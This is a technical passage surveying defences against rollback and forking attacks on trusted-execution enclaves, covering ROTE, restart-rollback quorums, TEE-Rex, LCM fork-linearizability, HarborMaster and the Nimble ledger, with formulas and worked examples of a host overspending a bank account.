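ROTE uses several machines, unlike Intel's counters and CloneBuster, which both work within a single machine. Matetic and colleagues argue that one machine cannot prevent rollback efficiently, but that in many practical settings several SGX processors can help one another. When an enclave updates its state, enclaves on the other machines store a counter for it. After a restart, the enclave retrieves the counter from them and compares it with the one in its sealed file.

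ROTE uses the basic counter algorithm but keeps the counter in the protected memory of running enclaves, which does not wear out and which no host can edit. A host can still erase the counter by restarting its machine, which causes most of ROTE's complications.

### The three protocols

Each machine in the group runs a system service called the Rollback Enclave, which keeps a local table with one counter for each application enclave on that machine. The service also has its own counter, which it increments whenever an entry in the table changes, and the group stores only that counter. Intel's service similarly protected a whole tree of counters with one root hash.

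Suppose the bank's enclave runs on machine A. Its counter is at 41, and the counter of A's Rollback Enclave is at 900. An update then goes as follows:

1. The bank's enclave asks A's Rollback Enclave to raise its counter.
2. The Rollback Enclave raises the bank's counter to 42 in the local table and its own counter to 901.
3. It signs the number 901 and sends it to the Rollback Enclaves on the other machines.
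4. Each of these helpers records 901 as A's latest number and replies with an echo.
5. Once enough echoes have arrived to make a quorum, A's Rollback Enclave checks them and sends each one back to the helper it came from.
6. Each helper checks the returned echo and sends a final confirmation.
7. After a quorum of confirmations, A's Rollback Enclave accepts the new table and seals it with the number 901.
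8. It notifies the bank's enclave, which accepts its own new state and seals it with the number 42.

When machine A restarts, its Rollback Enclave first sets up new session keys with the helpers. It gets its sealed file from the host and reads the number inside. It then requests A's counter from the helpers, which reply with signed values for A and for every other machine in the group. The Rollback Enclave compares the number in its file with the highest value reported for A and halts if the two differ. It uses the other values to rebuild its record of the group, which it needs to act as a helper again.

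An application uses a third protocol when it starts or needs to check its state. The bank's enclave gets its file from the host and requests the bank's counter from the Rollback Enclave. The Rollback Enclave first checks with the group again whether its own table is current, then looks up the counter and returns it. The bank's enclave compares this counter with the one in its file.

ROTE still raises the counter before the application saves its file, so a power cut between steps 7 and 8 leaves the bank with a file numbered 41 and a counter at 42. A power cut between steps 4 and 7 can do more damage, because it leaves the Rollback Enclave's own file out of date, and every application on the machine depends on it.

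### Why the echoes go back

Although the helpers have already replied that they stored the number, steps 5 and 6 protect against a helper that restarts in the middle of an update. For example, an attacker might be able to delay messages in a group with three helpers, B, C and D, where two must answer.

| Step | What happens | B has | C has | D has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sends out 901, but only B's copy arrives | 901 | 900 | 900 |
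| 2 | B sends its echo, and its host restarts it | Nothing | 900 | 900 |
| 3 | B recovers A's number from C and D | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 4 | C's copy arrives, and C sends its echo | 900 | 901 | 900 |

A now has two echoes, but only C still has 901. If A accepted the update now, its host could restart it from the old file while C was unreachable. B and D would report 900, so A would accept the old file. The attacker can do this with a restart and some slow messages, without breaking any hardware. In ROTE, A sends B's echo back to B. B finds that the echo no longer matches its table, so it does not send A a confirmation.

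Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025), in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, describe the two rounds as writing the number to a quorum and then reading it back from the same quorum. They consider this safe but note that it can stall. If C goes offline between the rounds, A cannot use D to complete the update, because D was not in the first round.

### How large the group has to be

ROTE's threat model allows the attacker to break SGX itself on some machines, whose Rollback Enclaves may then lie. Let *f* be the largest number of such machines and *u* the largest number that may be unreachable at any time. Matetic and colleagues give the size of the group as

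$$n = f + 2u + 1$$

The formula follows from the worst case. During an update, *u* machines are unreachable and miss the new number. At the restart they are back, but a different *u* machines, which did store the number, are unreachable. Only the machines that were reachable both times can report the new number. Since *f* of them may give false answers, there must be at least *f* + 1 of them.

The enclave can never wait for more than *n* − *u* answers, so the quorum is

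$$q = n - u = f + u + 1$$

Any two quorums then have at least

$$2q - n = 2(f + u + 1) - (f + 2u + 1) = f + 1$$

machines in common. With *f* = 1 and *u* = 1, the group has four machines, three must answer, and any two sets of three overlap in at least two. The next table shows the worst case after A has raised its number from 900 to 901.

| Machine | During the update | After A's restart |
|---|---|---|
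| B, compromised | Confirms 901 | Reports 900 |
| C | Confirms 901 | Reports 901 |
| D | Confirms 901 | Unreachable |
| E | Unreachable | Reports 900 |

A takes the highest answer, 901, and rejects the old file. If B reported too high a number instead, A would reject a good file, but that only stops the program.

Three machines would not be enough, because A could then wait for only two answers. It might store 901 on B and C and later get answers from B and D, which would both report 900.

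### Several instances of one program

A restarted enclave has to find its old counter, so the counter must belong to the program, not to a single run. Two instances of the bank's program on machine A therefore share a counter. If the program ignores a rise of two in the counter, the double payment of 300 works against ROTE as it does against Intel's counters. Raising the counter at start-up and checking it before every output stops the attack here too. If a read takes 2 milliseconds, as it can in a ROTE group on a local network, the program can produce up to 500 outputs a second, compared with 7 to 17 with Intel's counters.

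The host could also start a second Rollback Enclave on machine A and connect some applications to each. Both would open the same sealed table, numbered 900, and pass the check. Once one moves to 901, the other detects the higher number the next time an application requests a counter from it, because every such request includes a check with the group. The new session keys at start-up can also help, because an older Rollback Enclave can no longer get an update confirmed if the helpers keep only the newest keys for each machine.

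ROTE does not connect instances on different machines. The bank's counter is in A's local table, and an instance on machine E would have a separate entry in E's table, though both machines are in the same group. This hardly matters for a program whose sealed file ties it to one chip, but a program that fetches its data from a provider could run on every machine in the group, with a fresh counter on each. Capping the number of instances would require one counter for the whole program. The helpers could store one, but ROTE organises its tables by machine.

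### Setting up the group

All of this assumes there is only one group. A host that controlled the machines during set-up could start two Rollback Enclaves on each and form two complete groups, each with consistent counters. It could then run one history of the bank's account with the first group and a different one with the second.

According to Briongos, Soriente and colleagues, ROTE relies on a trusted administrator to prevent this. The administrator gives secret keys to the members and makes sure that no machine gets keys for more than one enclave. To do this, it uses SGX's linkable attestation, the pseudonymous mode in which a verifier can recognise a machine it has seen before. A dishonest or careless administrator could undo this protection. Briongos and colleagues object that such trusted parties are hard to find in practice, and that this kind of defence may itself need protection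 against cloning.

A later system, Narrator, replaces the administrator with a blockchain. A new member computes a hash of its sealing key, which is the same for every instance of that enclave on that chip, and checks the ledger for it. If the hash is already there, the enclave stops, on the assumption that a clone has already joined. Otherwise it writes the hash to the ledger and joins. This works only if the host delivers an up-to-date ledger. Briongos, Soriente and colleagues suggest using CloneBuster instead. Each new member would check its processor's cache for a clone while joining, but the detector would still be weak against a dishonest cloud company.

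### Resetting the whole group

Matetic and colleagues claim that the only way to violate the integrity of an application's data under ROTE is to reset every machine in the group to its initial state. To return the bank's account to 300, an attacker therefore has to erase the records of every other application in the group too, and the owners of those applications are likely to notice.

An accident, such as a power failure, can also restart all the machines together. Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues (2023) point out in *RR* that ROTE then loses its counters, because it keeps them in volatile enclave memory. The Rollback Enclaves still have sealed files on disk, but none of them can tell whether its file is the latest, and no helper is still running that they could ask. The operators can leave the applications locked or set up the group again from the beginning. If they set it up again, a host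 may be able to supply the bank's first file.

*Trust Management as a Service* (2020) notes that ROTE's protection is considered less robust than that of a platform's own counters. The paper's service, PALÆMON, therefore stores the latest file versions for many enclaves and protects its own state with an SGX counter, which survives a power cut. Intel has since withdrawn that counter, so the design can no longer rely on it on Linux.

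Putting the machines in different places gives the best protection against an accident that affects them all, but distance makes ROTE slow. On a local network, Matetic and colleagues measured an overhead of 1 to 2 milliseconds per update, and simulated groups of up to 20 machines stayed within about 3 milliseconds. For groups of two to six machines in distant parts of the world, updates and reads took roughly 200 to 1,400 milliseconds. A bank that waits for each update could make at least 500 payments a second with the local group, but less than one a second at 1,400 milliseconds. The distant groups are often slower than the Intel counters that ROTE was meant to improve on, which took 80 to 250 milliseconds.

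ROTE also cannot replace a member that has failed permanently. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) calls this ability critical for production systems.

### Why one rollback can split three machines

Ordinary replicated services need 2*f* + 1 machines to tolerate *f* crashes, and 3*f* + 1 if the faulty machines may send false messages. Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a research blog on distributed computing, shows that 2*f* + 1 is not enough for a group of enclaves if the host can return them to an earlier state, even though each enclave runs only its measured code.

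The argument concerns agreement, in which all honest machines must settle on the same value. It assumes partial synchrony, in which messages may be late for an unknown length of time but eventually arrive promptly. The attacker controls the host of one machine, B, and can block B's messages and return B to its initial state, but B always runs the correct program. The other machines, A and C, are honest.

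Suppose the bank's balance of 300 is enough for only one of two payments, and the machines have to agree on which one to make. A has received user 1's request, and C has received user 2's. Messages between A and C are slow.

1. The attacker starts B, gives it user 1's request and lets it communicate only with A.
2. A hears nothing from C. For all A can tell, C has crashed, and a group that tolerates one fault must be able to go on without it. A and B therefore settle on paying user 1.
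3. The attacker returns B to its initial state, gives it user 2's request and lets it communicate only with C.
4. C hears nothing from A, and C and B settle on paying user 2.

By the time the messages between A and C arrive, both payments have gone out. B sent no false message in either conversation, but the rollback had erased its record of the first before the second began. Cloning B, so that two instances run at the same time, would split the group just as well. The same reasoning applies to larger groups if A, B and C each stand for up to *f* machines, so agreement is impossible whenever *f* is at least a third of *n*.

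This limit also applies to ROTE. A compromised machine can also refuse to answer, so the group needs *u* to be at least *f* to keep working. With *u* = *f*, ROTE's formula gives 3*f* + 1 machines. A smaller *u* requires fewer machines, but it lets the *f* compromised machines halt the group by refusing to answer.

Designs that need only 2*f* + 1 members, such as *Pallas and Aegis*, make a restarted enclave rejoin the group under a new identity. After step 3, C would not recognise B's new identity, so it would not count B's vote. Decentralized Thoughts adds that the first list of valid identities must come from a trusted set-up or an outside service, and that at least *f* + 1 members must stay up at all times. If more than *f* members restart together, too few are left to readmit them, and the system halts.

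### Separate limits for rollbacks and crashes

A rolled-back enclave runs the right code on old data, so it is far more predictable than a machine that may give arbitrary false answers. Guarding against such answers from every machine is therefore safe but wasteful. A rollback can happen only after a restart, which the enclave can detect because it has just run its start-up code. Dinis and colleagues built their restart-rollback model on these facts. After a restart, a machine marks all its answers as suspicious until it has checked with enough others that its data are current.

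The model has two fixed limits. $M_R$ is the largest number of machines that an attacker might roll back, and *F* is the largest number that may be unreachable at once. A third number, *s*, counts the suspicious answers to a particular request. Three requirements determine the size of the group, *N*, and the numbers of machines that must answer a write, *W*, and a read, *R*:

- A write has to survive the worst rollback, so *W* must be larger than $M_R$.
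- Writes have to continue with *F* machines unreachable, so *N* − *F* must be at least *W*.
- After a write, *N* − *W* machines may have missed it, and up to min(*s*, $M_R$) of the others may have lost it. A read needs at least one answer more than these two numbers together.

The paper's smallest practical solution is

$$N = \max(M_R, F) + F + 1, \qquad W = \max(M_R, F) + 1, \qquad R = F + \min(s, M_R) + 1$$

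One of their test set-ups has three machines in the customer's data centre and four in another. The operator of the other data centre might roll back all four of its machines, so $M_R$ = 4, and they set *F* = 2. The formulas give *N* = 7, *W* = 5 and *R* = 3. If no machine has restarted recently, the customer can read from the three nearby machines without waiting for the distant ones. One suspicious answer raises the number of answers needed to four, and four or more raise it to seven.

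Unlike ROTE, this system can recover from a power cut that hits every machine, because the machines keep their data on disk. After such a power cut, all seven answers are suspect, so all seven machines have to reply before anyone can trust the result. If two of them stay offline, reads have to wait.

In tests with both limits set to two, the group handled about 200,000 reads and 110,000 writes a second, as many as a version that tolerates only crashes. A version designed to tolerate machines that send false messages handled about 30,000 reads and 2,000 writes a second.

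Dinis and colleagues used the model to build TEEMS, a service that protects ordinary cloud storage from rollback. The customer's encrypted files stay with an untrusted provider. For each file, TEEMS records the encryption key, the location and an authentication code for the latest version. If the provider returns an older version, the code does not match. In a standard benchmark with Redis, a widely used data store, writes took about twice as long as with Redis alone, because updating this metadata adds a second trip to a distant machine. Reads took about the same time as with Redis alone, because of the nearby machines.

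Keshavarzi and colleagues later found an error in the protocol that TEEMS uses for reads and writes. A writer counts confirmations without checking whether the machines that sent them have since restarted. A reader can therefore get the old value after much the same sequence of events as in the example with B, C and D. The quorum formulas do not prevent this, because B's first confirmation was genuine and B cleared its suspicion by querying machines that the write had not yet reached.

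### What honest restarts cost

Keshavarzi and colleagues also worked out exactly how many machines a group needs to store a value reliably. They count honest restarts as well as attacks. Let *k* be the number of faulty machines, meaning those that stay down, keep crashing or suffer a rollback, and let *r* be the number of these that suffer a rollback. A further *b* machines restart at least once but come back with their data intact. Reliable storage is possible if and only if

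$$n \ge 2k + \min(b, r) + 1$$

The minimum appears because there are two ways to deal with a machine that has restarted. One is to ignore its answers to reads from then on. A write then waits for *n* − *k* machines and a read for *k* + 1, so at least one machine takes part in both. That machine has never restarted, so it still has the value. To have *k* + 1 machines available that have never restarted, the group needs 2*k* + *b* + 1 in total. The machines don't need to store anything on disk.

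Alternatively, the group can trust restarted machines but make the quorums overlap more. Reads and writes each wait for *n* − *k* machines. If *n* = 2*k* + *r* + 1, every read quorum shares at least *r* + 1 machines with every write quorum, and an attacker can have rolled back at most *r* of them. This is ROTE's formula with *k* in place of *u* and *r* in place of *f*.

For *k* = 2 and *r* = 2, a group needs five members if no honest machine ever restarts, six if one does, and seven if two or more do. Seven is also the number it would need against two machines that give false answers. Routine maintenance therefore increases the number of machines needed to resist rollback attacks, because a reader cannot tell a harmless restart from a malicious one.

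The five-machine case is consistent with the argument that a rollback can split a group of fewer than 3*f* + 1, because here a restarted machine runs a special routine and can stay silent. In the earlier example, B went back to a state in which it seemed to be starting for the first time. An enclave cannot tell a first start from a later one by itself, so the group has to give it a way to do so, for example a key that each member receives at set-up and holds only in memory.

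Ignoring restarted machines forever is impractical in a service that runs for years, since sooner or later every machine restarts. Keshavarzi and colleagues therefore designed TEE-Rex, in which any number of machines can suffer rollbacks over time. A restarted machine discards its old data and rebuilds them from the others. The group needs

$$n \ge d + c + 1$$

machines, where *d* is the number that never come back for good and *c*, which is at least *d*, is the number that crash at least once. If *c* is larger than *d*, the group can even survive crashes of all its machines, provided that any two crashes are more than 12 maximum message delays apart. Four machines (*d* = 1, *c* = 2) can therefore lose one permanently and still recover from repeated rollbacks of the rest, one at a time.

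TEE-Rex prevents the problem with B's echo by numbering restarts. Each machine has an incarnation number that rises with each restart, and it announces the new number when it asks others for their data. In the example, B confirms the write under number 1, restarts and asks C for data under number 2. When C later confirms the write, it reports that B is now at 2. The writer discards B's earlier confirmation and contacts B again. The writer can also complete the quorum with a different machine, which ROTE does not allow.

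This works only if a machine never uses the same incarnation number twice, and earlier designs needed a hardware counter to guarantee that. TEE-Rex stores the numbers in the group instead, so even the group's own recovery needs no hardware counter. A restarting machine requests its last number from the others, adds one, and has a quorum record the result before using it. Without crashes, a read or a write takes four message delays, the same as the two rounds of a ROTE update.

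TEE-Rex never returns an old value, however many machines crash, but it stops if they all restart at once, because each restarted machine waits for data from one that has not restarted.

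## LCM: detecting forks from what clients remember

ROTE and its successors store the latest number on a group of machines. A service's clients can also store it, since each can keep the last reply it received. In 2017, Brandenburger and colleagues used this idea in a protocol called Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), which needs neither hardware counters nor helper machines. A host can still fork an enclave under LCM, but clients can detect the fork, and the host will find it hard to join the branches again.

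### What separated clients cannot detect

The idea comes from research on file servers that predates enclaves. Free-software projects often keep their code on servers that many people can reach. Li, Krohn and colleagues, in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, cite a 2003 break-in at Debian, a version of Linux, in which the attacker gained full control of the main code server. The administrators froze development for several days while they assessed the damage. Digital signatures prevent such an intruder from altering files unnoticed, but the intruder can still withhold the newest version.

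Mazières and Shasha (2002), in *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage*, asked what users can still guarantee if the server is dishonest. No system can guarantee that users will notice all misbehaviour at once. Suppose Alice logs in, changes a file and logs out. Bob then logs in, and the server gives him the old version of the file. Bob receives exactly what an honest server would have sent if Alice had never logged in, so he cannot detect the deception unless he hears from Alice some other way. An enclave's clients face the same problem after a rollback.

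Mazières and Shasha therefore proposed a weaker goal, fork consistency. If the server hides even one of Alice's changes from Bob, it must hide all their later changes from each other, and they will notice as soon as they talk about their work.

SUNDR is a file system with this property. In its simplest version, the server keeps a list of all operations, and users sign each new operation together with the entire history before it. Before signing, they check that the history contains their own previous operation. If the server hides one of Alice's changes from Bob, he signs a history without it. From then on, each of them signs only continuations of their own history. The server cannot show Bob any of Alice's later operations, because her signatures on them cover the hidden change.

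According to Li and colleagues, no system can give a stronger guarantee without an online trusted party. With one, users can limit how long a fork stays hidden. Li and colleagues suggest a trusted "time stamp box" that updates one file every five seconds. Users who see its latest update know that the server cannot have separated them for more than five seconds.

### Linearizability and fork-linearizability

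Researchers now usually call this property fork-linearizability, after the stronger property of linearizability. A service is linearizable if its replies look as though it had handled all requests one at a time, each at some moment between the request and its reply.

For the exact definitions, let σ be the sequence of requests and replies that the clients observe, and let *F* be the program's rule. Cachin, shelat and Shraer, in *Efficient Fork-Linearizable Access to Untrusted Shared Memory*, call σ linearizable if its operations can be put in a single order π, one after another, such that

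1. if one operation finished before another began, it also comes first in π, and
2. the replies are those that *F* gives for the operations in this order.

The forked bank fails this test because its three payments together exceed the balance, so *F* would not have approved all three in any order.

Fork-linearizability allows each client *i* its own order. For every client there must be a selection $\sigma_i$ of the completed operations in σ, and an order $\pi_i$ of that selection, such that

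1. $\sigma_i$ contains all of client *i*'s own completed operations,
2. $\pi_i$ keeps the real-time order of the operations in $\sigma_i$,
3. the replies in $\pi_i$ are those that *F* gives, and
4. if an operation *o* appears in both $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$, exactly the same operations precede it in both, in the same order.

Under the fourth condition, two clients on different branches may share a history up to the fork, but no operation after the fork can appear in both of their orders.

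The forked bank can satisfy all four conditions. The order for users 1 and 2 contains the payments of 100 and 200, the order for user 3 contains only the other payment of 100, and each order is correct by itself. Fork-linearizability therefore prevents the host from hiding the loss by merging the two histories, but it does not protect the bank's money.

Cachin and colleagues also proved that any protocol that guarantees the property with an untrusted server must sometimes make one client wait for another, even when the server is honest. If the other client crashes at that point, the first waits forever.

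### The LCM protocol

In SUNDR, clients check one another's signed records. LCM leaves most of this checking to the enclave, which clients trust to compute correctly but not to have the latest state.

An administrator first attests the enclave and gives it two keys, one for its saved state and one for messages. All clients receive the message key. The enclave seals the keys to disk, so it can restart without another attestation.

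Each client stores the number *t* of its last operation and a hash *h* of the service's history up to that operation. It also stores the number of the latest operation it knows a majority of clients have seen. The enclave keeps the current *t* and *h*, and a table *V*. For each client, *V* contains the number and hash from the enclave's last reply to that client, and the number of the last reply the client has acknowledged.

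When client *i* requests operation *o*, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The client sends *o* together with its stored number and hash, encrypted with the message key.
2. The enclave compares the number and hash with the client's entry in *V*, and halts if either differs.
3. It raises *t* by one, carries out the operation and extends the hash chain:

$$h_t = \text{Hash}(h_{t-1} \,\|\, o \,\|\, t \,\|\, i)$$

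4. It updates the client's entry in *V* and works out which operations a majority has seen.
5. It encrypts the program's state and *V*, and has the host save them.
6. It replies with the result, the new number and hash, the latest majority-stable number and the hash that the client sent.
7. The client checks that the returned hash is its own old one, which ties the reply to its request, and stores the new values.

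The comparison in step 2 detects replayed requests and old files. It also serves as an acknowledgement, because a client can send the latest hash only if it received the last reply.

LCM can also resolve the crash dilemma that makes plain counters hard to use. Suppose the power fails during a payment of 100, before the new file reaches the disk. The client has received no reply, so its hash still matches the old file. It sends the request again, marked as a retry, and the enclave carries it out. If the new file reached the disk before the power failed, the enclave recognises the retry and resends the saved result instead of paying twice. If the client received the reply and the host then restores the old file, the client's next request contains a newer hash than the file, and the enclave halts.

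This works only when that client returns. If other clients send the next requests and their entries match the old file, the enclave processes them as usual.

### Three clients and two instances

Suppose three clients, all employees of one company, share an account with a balance of 300. Each has checked the balance once, so their last operations are numbered 1, 2 and 3. The host starts a second instance, B, from the latest file while the first, A, is still running. The host then connects clients 1 and 2 to A and client 3 to B.

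| Request | Instance | Client sends | Client receives | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 pays 100 | A | 1, $h_1$ | 4, $h_4$ | 200 |
| Client 2 pays 200 | A | 2, $h_2$ | 5, $h_5$ | 0 |
| Client 3 pays 100 | B | 3, $h_3$ | 4, $h'_4$ | 200 |

Every check succeeds, and the account has paid out 400. The fork stays hidden as long as the host keeps client 3 on B and the others on A.

Suppose the host wants to return to a single history and sends client 3's next request to A. The request contains the number 4 and the hash $h'_4$, but A's entry for client 3 still has 3 and $h_3$, so A halts. Moving client 1 to B fails too, because client 1 would send 4 and $h_4$, but B's entry for client 1 has 1 and $h_1$.

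The halt may not alert anyone, because all of A's messages pass through the host. The host can drop the warning, restart A from its last file and deliver client 3's retry to B, so client 3 would notice only a slow reply. The check prevents the host from merging the branches, but the clients still need a way to learn that there are two.

Brandenburger and colleagues state that LCM ensures fork-linearizability for every operation, but their published algorithm seems to allow an exception. Client 2's payment request contains 2 and $h_2$, which match the entries in both A and B. The host can therefore deliver a copy of the request to B after client 3's payment. B numbers it 5 and reduces its balance from 200 to 0, just as A did. If clients 1 and 3 now check the balance, each sees the effect of client 2's payment, although a different payment came before it in each branch. This violates the fourth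 condition. Cachin and colleagues use a similar trick in their proof that clients must sometimes wait, but LCM never makes one client wait for another.

The exception applies to only one request per client after a fork. Client 2's next request contains the number 5 and the hash $h_5$, while B has the same number but a different hash, which reveals the fork.

### When an operation becomes stable

Clients can also notice a fork when their operations fail to become stable. An operation is stable with respect to another client once that client has completed a higher-numbered operation. It is stable among a majority once this holds for more than half of all clients, counting the one that requested it.

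In the example, suppose clients 1 and 2 each send another request to A, and these become operations 6 and 7. Client 2's request acknowledges operation 5, which shows that client 2 has seen a history containing client 1's payment (operation 4). Two of the three clients have now seen that payment, so it is stable. On B, client 3's payment never becomes stable, however many requests client 3 sends, because no other client acknowledges operations there.

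Client 3 could therefore call a colleague if a payment is not stable by the end of the day. The colleague would report a balance of 0 instead of 200. However, the payment would also remain unstable if the host were honest and the other two employees were on holiday. Clients can avoid such false alarms by sending empty requests regularly, but then they have to stay online.

The company can prevent the loss by acting on a payment only once it is stable. Any two majorities share at least one client, and that client cannot follow both branches, so at most one branch can produce stable operations. Brandenburger and colleagues note that these operations are linearizable. If four clients are split evenly, neither branch has a majority, so the company makes no payments on either. Payments are slower under this rule because each one has to wait until other employees have used the service.

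### Speed and trust

Brandenburger and colleagues tested LCM on a desktop PC with a simple database in an SGX enclave. Up to 32 simulated clients read and wrote entries of 100 bytes. When the enclave processed requests in batches of up to 16, LCM achieved 72 to 98 percent of the throughput of the same database without rollback protection. Without batching, it achieved 67 to 95 percent. LCM adds 45 bytes to each request and 46 to each reply, so the slowdown is smaller for larger entries. With eight clients, throughput fell by 20 percent for entries of 100 bytes and by 11 percent for entries of 2,500 bytes.

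A version that simulated Intel's counter with a 60-millisecond pause completed about 12 operations a second, and LCM with batching was 96 to 2,063 times as fast. LCM's advantage would be smaller over ROTE on a local network.

The best figures come from tests that let the operating system delay disk writes. In that mode, a power cut may destroy a state whose number and hash a client has already received. The enclave would then halt at that client's next request, even though the host was honest. When the database waited for each write to reach the disk, LCM achieved 71 to 75 percent of the unprotected database's throughput when both used batches.

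LCM's low overhead depends on clients trusting one another completely. They all share one message key, so any client can send requests in another's name. If a client gave the key to the host, the host could forge replies without using the enclave. SUNDR gives each user a separate signing key, and Li and colleagues explain that honest users keep their guarantee among themselves even if other users help the server.

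That protection requires larger messages. Cachin and colleagues estimate that the original SUNDR protocol would send 380 megabytes per operation with 10,000 users. Their own protocol reduces this to 40 kilobytes, but they concede that it is more vulnerable to users who collude with the server. LCM's 91 bytes do not grow with the number of clients.

LCM therefore suits colleagues who share a database on a rented machine, but not a bank whose customers might profit from a fork, since one dishonest customer could give the host the key.

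### Histories instead of instances

LCM has a more basic limit as a way of counting copies, because clients remember histories, not how many instances were running. If three clients compare hashes and find all three incompatible, the host has kept at least three branches, but it may have run them on three instances at once or on one instance that it kept restarting from different files. The clients also cannot find more branches than there are clients.

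LCM cannot detect an instance that no client has used, because no client remembers it. This hardly matters for a database, since an instance that receives no requests does nothing. But a program that works without requests, such as a long simulation, could run in a hundred copies undetected if all its clients used the same one. Even when clients discover a fork, the extra instance may have run for months and may have stopped long ago.

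LCM also makes it easier to move a program between machines, because it doesn't need a hardware counter, which would tie the program to one chip. The old enclave attests a new one on the target machine, sends it the key for the saved state, stops serving requests and hands over its current state. Clients notice nothing, and no administrator has to help. However, the old machine's host may still have a sealed file from before the move and can use it to start the old enclave again. Two instances then run on different machines, and LCM detects this only if a client who has used the new enclave reaches the old one.

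Requiring majority stability limits how many branches can get their results accepted, but not how many instances run, because no party in LCM can refuse an instance permission to start.

### HarborMaster: comparing the records of machines

In a large computing job, the other machines can remember what is needed to detect a rollback. *HarborMaster* (Mishra, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for clusters in which many protected workers share a task. It starts from the observation that a rollback violates causality, the rule that an effect cannot exist without its cause.

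Suppose worker A completes step 42 and sends the result to worker B, which uses it. If the host then rolls A back to step 41, B's records still contain a result from a step that A no longer has a record of. Neither worker needs to notice this in HarborMaster, because the workers log which events depend on which, and a separate auditing service searches the logs for such contradictions.

The workers don't have to agree on a counter value at every step, so the system avoids most of the coordination delay. Mishra and colleagues ran it in confidential virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP and measured a logging overhead of 8 to 35 percent. The cluster's speed still grew in proportion to the number of workers, as it did without protection.

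The auditor can find a contradiction only if some other record depends on the steps that A lost. If A sent nothing after step 41, no other record does, so the auditor can't detect the rollback. The audit would also miss a cloned worker that never communicates with the rest of the cluster, just as LCM can't detect attacks on an enclave without clients.

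## Nimble and other replicated ledgers

A program with no clients and no other programs working alongside it needs a record outside the host's control, such as a ledger, and proof that the copy the host delivers is current. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) describes a ledger service that supplies this proof with every answer. A cloud provider runs the service, but customers do not have to trust the provider.

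### The endorsers

Nimble separates the guarantee that a reader never receives an old entry as the latest one from the guarantee that the service keeps answering. A dishonest provider can always break the second by turning off the machines, so Angel and colleagues use trusted code only for the first. Ordinary cloud storage holds the full contents of every ledger, and untrusted processes called coordinators handle the requests.

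Nimble's trusted part is a small program called an endorser, which runs in a TEE. Each ledger is a hash chain, where each link contains a block of data and the hash of the previous link. For each ledger, an endorser keeps only the latest link and its position, a number that rises by one with each new link. It stores these in protected memory, never on disk, and has no command to revert to an earlier link. An endorser that crashes loses its signing key and its memory, and cannot return. Nimble therefore runs several endorsers (three in the published tests) and works as long as a majority are running.

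At set-up, each endorser creates a signing key, and its TEE attests the matching public key. The hash of the list of public keys becomes the permanent identity of the Nimble service. A provider could start ten Nimble services and keep a different history in each, but each would have its own identity. The customer's program must therefore have the right identity built in, or receive it from someone other than the host.

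### Creating a ledger, appending and reading

To create a ledger, the bank's program sends a label ℓ. Each endorser checks that it has no ledger with this label, starts one at position 0, and signs a statement that it has done so.

Suppose the ledger has reached position 41, which records a balance of 300. To add an entry, the program sends the label, a block *b* and the position it expects the block to take, 42. The coordinator saves the block in cloud storage and forwards the request to the endorsers. Each endorser refuses unless its own position is 41. Otherwise it computes the new link and signs it with its key *K*:

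$$t_{42} = (\text{Hash}(t_{41}),\ b), \qquad a = \text{Sign}_K(\text{append},\ id,\ \ell,\ t_{42},\ 42)$$

where *id* is the identity of the service.

To read the latest entry, the program sends the label and a fresh nonce. Each endorser signs its latest link, the position and the nonce. The nonce stops the host from replaying signatures from an earlier read.

For either operation, the coordinator collects matching signatures from more than half of the endorsers, two out of three or three out of five. Angel and colleagues call this set a receipt. The customer's program checks that the keys belong to attested endorsers and that all the signatures cover the same content. It can instead leave these checks to another small attested program that Nimble provides.

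Because any two majorities overlap, at least one endorser that signed the entry at position 42 also signs any later read. All signatures in a receipt must agree, so no valid receipt for a later read can show 41 as the latest position, and the ledger is therefore linearizable.

The endorsers do not check who wrote a block, so a dishonest coordinator can append blocks of its own. The bank's program therefore signs each block's label, state and position with a key that only it holds. A forged block has no valid signature. If the coordinator appends the block from position 41 again at 43, the signature is valid, but the signed position is still 41.

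### Crashes and clones

A program with a lot of data can keep it in ordinary storage and put only a hash in the ledger. For example, it first saves the data as file number 42, then appends the hash at position 42 in the ledger. If it crashes between the two steps, it finds on restart that the file is one ahead of the ledger and finishes the append.

With a plain counter, this order let the host overspend the account by collecting two files numbered 42 and using both. Nimble accepts only one hash at position 42, so only one of the files will ever pass the check. The host may be able to choose which one by timing its crashes, but if the bank waits for the receipt before paying, neither file will have led to a payment by then.

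The expected position also stops clones from creating separate histories. Suppose instances A and B have both loaded the balance of 300 at position 41. A appends a balance of 0 at 42 and pays out the 300. When B also tries to append at 42, the endorsers refuse. B then reads the ledger, finds a balance of 0 and rejects the payment. Both instances can keep running, on the same or different machines, but they share one history. B still has to read the ledger before it reports a balance, or it may give a customer the old figure from its memory.

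### Replacing the endorsers

Since a crashed endorser never returns, the provider has to replace endorsers before it loses a majority. A careless replacement would allow the forks that the design is meant to prevent. If the provider copied the latest state to three new endorsers while the old three were still working, it could connect instance A to the old group and instance B to the new one. Each group would accept a different entry at position 42, and both entries would have valid receipts.

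Nimble prevents this with a three-step handover, which the untrusted coordinator runs and whose result the endorsers check. Suppose $e_4$, $e_5$ and $e_6$ will replace $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$.

1. **Finalize.** The coordinator sends the old endorsers the list of the new public keys. Each old endorser signs a last statement containing its entire state, the list of its own group and the list of the next group. It then erases its signing key. The coordinator needs such statements from a majority.
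2. **Initialize.** The coordinator sends each new endorser the identity of the service, both lists and a proposed starting state. The new endorser accepts all this unchecked and signs a statement of what it received, but it does not process any requests yet.
3. **Activate.** The coordinator sends each new endorser the statements from the first two steps. The endorser starts work only if a majority of the old group named this new group as the successor, a majority of the new group received the same starting state, and that state continues every final state in the old group's statements.

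The last check is necessary because the old endorsers may be at different positions. Suppose $e_1$ and $e_2$ have reached position 42 but $e_3$ is still at 41, and the coordinator finalizes $e_2$ and $e_3$. It must then supply the block that $e_3$ missed, and the new endorsers add that block to $e_3$'s chain and compare the result with the proposed state. The coordinator cannot start the new group at 41, because adding blocks to $e_2$'s chain cannot shorten it.

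Angel and colleagues argue that no entry with a receipt can disappear in this handover. A majority of the old endorsers signed the entry, and a majority finalized, so at least one did both. It must have signed the entry first, because finalizing erased its key. Its final state therefore includes the entry, and so does the new group's starting state. The old group also cannot keep running alongside the new one. Once two of its three members have erased their keys, the third cannot produce a receipt alone.

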